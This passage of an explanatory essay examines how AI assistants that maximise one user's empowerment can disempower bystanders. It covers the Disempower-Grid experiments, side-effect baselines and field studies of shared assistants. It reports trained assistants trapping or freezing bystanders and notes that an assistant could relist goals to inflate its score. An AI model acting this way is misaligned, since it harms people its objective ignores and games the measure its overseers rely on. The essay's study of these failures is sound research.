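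Relisting can raise P more than helping does. If the assistant carries out no plan but splits Ada's options into sixteen, P rises from 0.30 to 1.54, compared with 0.83 under plan A with the original list. An assistant that could influence the list of goals would have a strong incentive to do this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a robot maximising people's ability to attain goals can game the choice of goals, and they leave a proposed repair to another paper. They don't claim that this measure, or either of the two they compare it with, is a safe objective by itself.

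The scale doesn't get rid of utility monsters either. It limits how much each goal can count but not how many goals a person can have, so a long enough list of goals could give Ben any amount of power. The curve that comes from the disempowerment focus stops him from dominating because it levels off. The same curve would also restrain a utility monster in a sum of utilities, so this isn't an advantage of measuring options.

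## What happens to the person who is not being helped

Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone on its list, but if an assistant works only for Ada, she is the only person on that list. Ben and Cleo still live with the assistant, so they are bystanders, meaning people affected by an assistant that is working for someone else.

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* that assistive technology is often used where relatives or carers are also present. They showed that maximising one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's, which they call bystander disempowerment. They built Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated worlds, to find out how often this happens, and extended the study in 2026.

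### Twenty-five squares and three characters

Each world is a 5 by 5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each get a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither reward depends on the other's. The assistant learns by trial and error. There are 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. At the first level the assistant can only push the boxes next to it, and at the second it can also pull them. At the third it has no body and can move any box on the grid, and at the fourth it can also freeze the bystander. One version of the assistant maximises the user's empowerment, and the other infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it.

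To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each of their possible first moves many times while everyone else moves at random. Everyone then moves at random, and the program records which square the person is on three steps after the start. The score is the mutual information between the first move and the final square, with all first moves equally likely. This is simpler to compute than channel capacity. It also differs from effective empowerment, because the simulated people don't really move at random.

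The bystander counts as disempowered if helping the user leaves the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would. The researchers' theorem is, roughly, that this happens when the assistant systematically picks actions that raise the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. To illustrate with a single decision, suppose a robot is standing in the corridor between Ada and the kitchen, next to a trolley.

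| Robot's action | Change for Ada | Change for Ben | Random robot | Ada's robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the trolley along, blocking Ben's door | +1 bit | −1 bit | 25% | 50% |
| Step aside | +1 bit | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Turn round | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |

The last two columns show how often each robot picks each action. Ada's robot has no reason to prefer either stepping aside or pushing the trolley, so it does each half the time. Ben loses half a bit on average with Ada's robot, compared with a quarter of a bit with the random robot. Ada's robot isn't trying to harm him, but it chooses the harmful action more often than the random robot does.

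### How often it happened, and how

The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on its abilities, and the one that inferred the user's goal did so in 49 to 96 percent. With 100 layouts for each level of ability, any of these rates could be off by up to about ten percentage points, but overall, inferring the user's goal clearly didn't protect the bystander and did worse than widening the user's options. This may be because widening someone's options involves clearing space in general, some of which a bystander can also use, while reaching one goal requires only one clear path.

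An earlier version of the study, from November 2025, shows how the harm happens. In one of its layouts, the assistant is in the user's way and the bystander is in a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes a box aside to let the user out, and the box traps the bystander there. Moving aside without touching the box would help the user just as much. The assistant could pull the box back later, but it never does, because its objective doesn't reward doing so.

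An assistant that could freeze the bystander for four steps did so more often as training went on, although its reward depended only on the user's empowerment. Presumably this is because a frozen person can't get in the user's way. In Shah and colleagues' model, other people's actions likewise count as interference. A four-step freeze also outlasts the three-step horizon, so the frozen person has no control over where they will be when the horizon ends.

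More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. An assistant that can pull boxes as well as push them can undo its mistakes, and one without a body can't block a hallway by standing in it. In the 2025 experiments, an assistant that could only push was less useful to the user but harmed the bystander about as much as one that could also pull.

The 2025 version relied mainly on four layouts that the researchers designed by hand to include a bottleneck. Its simulated people learned by trial and error, and it measured the bystander's loss by comparing the beginning of the assistant's training with the end. The later version uses a program to generate the layouts, gives the simulated people a standard method for finding the shortest route to their goals, and adds the theorem.

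These are better tests, but the program builds every layout so that the user needs help and the bystander can be made worse off. It starts the user in a square with few exits and boxes them in. It gives the bystander a goal within reach and keeps the other boxes off the shortest route to it. Because the layouts aren't a random sample of homes, the rates show that harm is common under these conditions but don't measure how often a robot would trap someone at home.

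The simulated people also can't complain. Ben would shout or move the trolley himself, whereas the bystander in the grid just looks for another way round. The score also covers only the next three steps, so a blocked exit four squares away doesn't lower it, while a box right beside the bystander does, even if they can easily walk around it.

### Adding the bystander's score

The simplest remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. The assistant described in the previous section, which came from this study, did this by maximising the equally weighted sum of the two people's empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts but left the user somewhat worse off.

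The 110 layouts are all versions of one hand-designed grid. The researchers moved the goal and a key that people needed to enter it, but kept the walls, the boxes and everyone's starting positions the same. The user-only assistant disempowered the bystander in all but four versions. In those four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from blocking the hallway with the box. The rate of 106 out of 110 therefore mostly reflects the design of that one hallway. The researchers also evaluated the remedy only on layouts where harm had occurred, so the result doesn't show how much it would hinder the user when the bystander was never at risk.

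The improvement was also small. In the layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was about 2 percent higher than with a random assistant, and in the other layouts it was 0.6 percent lower, which could be due to chance. An appendix to the 2025 version reverses the counts, listing 51 layouts where the bystander gained and 55 where they were still disempowered. Either way, the remedy worked in about half the layouts.

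### A limit on losses

Adding the scores counts a bystander's gain as much as the user's, so Ada's assistant may end up working for Ben. The alternative is to let it maximise Ada's options as long as Ben's don't fall below some baseline. Suppose the assistant has time for one of three jobs. It can park Ada's mobility scooter in the hall, where it partly blocks Ben's door; park the scooter in the shed; or repair the garden gate, which Ben uses more than Ada does.

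| | Ada | Ben | Sum | Sum, ignoring Ben's gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter in the hall | +3 bits | −1 bit | 2 | 2 |
| Scooter in the shed | +1.5 bits | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Repair the gate | +0.5 bits | +2 bits | 2.5 | 0.5 |

An assistant that considers only Ada, the person it works for, parks the scooter in the hall. One that adds the scores repairs the gate, the job that helps Ada least. One with a rule that Ben must not lose anything puts the scooter in the shed.

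No change to Ben's weight in the sum leads to the shed. If his bits count for less than about 0.83 of Ada's, the scooter goes in the hall, and if they count for more, the assistant repairs the gate. To make the assistant choose the shed, the designers have to treat Ben's losses differently from his gains.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a milder way of doing this. Their machine acts first and other people act afterwards. It doesn't know exactly what the others want, but it has a range of possible value functions, each of which says how well someone could expect to do from a given state. In one version, the machine's own reward is supplemented by

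the sum over all value functions V of [ P(V) × the smaller of V(end) and V(start) ]

Here P(V) is the probability of each value function, and "start" and "end" are the states before and after the machine acts. The machine gets no extra reward for leaving others better off than they were at the start, but it is penalized for leaving them worse off. The last column of the table applies the same idea to bits. The scooter still goes in the hall, because Ada's 3 bits outweigh Ben's loss of 1. It goes in the shed only if each bit Ben loses counts as more than 1.5 of Ada's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's best plan might still harm others and do just enough good to make up for it.

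Another version, closer to option sets, rewards the machine for finishing in a state where other people can still use their skills. In one example, a worker carries a tool around all shift after finishing with it, so nobody else can do a job that needs it.

A strict limit on losses applies the no-one-loses test to bystanders, and it doesn't require weighing Ben's bits against Ada's. The limit gets harder to satisfy as the number of bystanders grows. Suppose each of a ward robot's plans has a 90 percent chance of leaving any given patient unharmed, independently of the other patients. Then 90 percent of plans pass with one bystander, but fewer than 5 percent pass with 29. The designers would have to choose a small loss to allow, partly because the robot's estimates are never exact.

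A limit measured in empowerment can also fail to protect what matters to the bystander. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can prefer an arrangement that gives them a lot of influence over things irrelevant to their goals, even if it puts all of those goals out of reach. Suppose Ben can reach the bathroom or the balcony, which gives him 1 bit of empowerment. If Ada's robot blocks both but gives him a lamp with sixteen colours, he has 4 bits, so the limit allows this. A measure based on goals would register the loss, provided it counts reaching the bathroom and the balcony as goals but not changing the lamp's colour.

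### What the bystander would otherwise have had

As with the no-one-loses test, the verdict depends on the baseline. Suppose Ben has 3 bits at nine o'clock. His sister is bringing him a key to the garden, and if the robot stayed switched off all morning, he would have 4 bits by ten. At half past nine, the robot parks the scooter across his door. If it did nothing more, he would have only 2 bits at ten. It then moves the scooter partway back, so he has 3 at ten.

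| Baseline | What Ben would have | What he has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 3 bits | 3 bits | No change |
| The robot does nothing all morning | 4 bits | 3 bits | A loss of 1 bit |
| The robot does nothing from now on | 2 bits | 3 bits | A gain of 1 bit |

Researchers who study side effects have found problems with all of these baselines. According to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), penalties based on the starting state lead a machine to interfere with changes it didn't cause. If a nurse raised the rails on a patient's bed for the night, a robot that had to keep the patient's options at their starting level would have a reason to lower the rails.

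Comparing outcomes with those of a robot that does nothing throughout avoids this but can cause offsetting, in which the robot undoes its own work. In a standard example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Offsetting appears only if the penalty also applies to saving the vase, so a limit that counts only losses would give Ada's robot no reason to take back something that had helped Ben.

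The third baseline is what would happen, at each step, if the robot stopped now. Using it removes all offsetting, including the useful kind. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shops. The wind may then knock over a vase inside. The robot is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterward, so the penalty gives it no reason to close it. In the same way, a robot that had parked a scooter across Ben's door would be penalized once and could then leave the scooter there.

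Doing nothing isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a machine driving a car on a motorway, and a robot halfway through lifting a patient is in much the same position. They also warn that a machine with a strong penalty may stop acting at all where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

Disempower-Grid's random assistant has a different weakness, because it does some harm itself. In the trolley example, it takes 0.25 bits from Ben. A robot that pushed the trolley in front of his door 20 percent of the time would take only 0.2 bits and be counted as harmless, although he would be better off without it. Random movements can also free someone by accident, and an assistant that left the person where they were would then look harmful. The published rates could therefore be lower or higher than rates measured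 against having no assistant. For a home, the fairest comparison is probably with what the bystander could do before anyone bought the robot, adjusted for changes that would have happened anyway. Someone other than Ada's robot should estimate those changes.

### Real homes and real bystanders

Nobody seems to have measured how a real assistant changes a bystander's options. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of language-model assistants that were designed around one user but came to involve other people. It found 118 distinct risks, 94 of them backed by the studies' own evidence. Only six concerned households and seven healthcare or care. Most of the roles it identified belonged to people who used the assistant or communicated through it, and about a fifth to people who were only overheard, recorded, mentioned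 in someone's files or exposed to what the assistant did.

Many of the problems involve privacy or confusion over who said what, but some limit what people can do. Scheduling assistants have committed groups to plans before checking that everyone was free. In families that shared an account, parents could read their children's conversations, and some parents made their children ask permission before using the assistant. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 27 percent of the risks. Chen and colleagues found no proven way to turn several people's preferences and limits into a plan that is both workable and fair. Their counts reflect what researchers have studied and don't measure how often problems occur.

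Field studies of shared assistants in 2026 were small and mostly examined how well the assistant fitted into daily life. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) left a robot with eight families for about four days to remind them about their routines. *Remindful* (2026) tested a reminder system with two people with dementia and their carers, for four and eight weeks, and asked about trust, burden and usefulness. One pair lived in a multigenerational house, where a kitchen screen reminded everyone who was there.

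*A Human-Centred AI System for Multi-Actor Planning and Collaboration in Family Learning* (2026) comes closer to the bystander's problem. Eleven families used a shared planning tool for tutoring their children. Grandparents didn't use it, but some mothers passed their own tasks on to them in person. A measure that covered only the tool's users could have counted the time this freed for the mothers but not the time it took from the grandparents.

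Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a large study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, but the study uses the word differently, to mean an assistant distorting its own user's beliefs, values or actions.

The clearest real examples of bystanders are the domestic workers in Britain interviewed for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026). They work in homes with AI-equipped cameras, doorbells and speakers that their employers control, and they often encounter more advanced AI there than in their own homes. A limit on losses could protect a cleaner from an employer's assistant only if the employer or the law required the assistant to count her losses.
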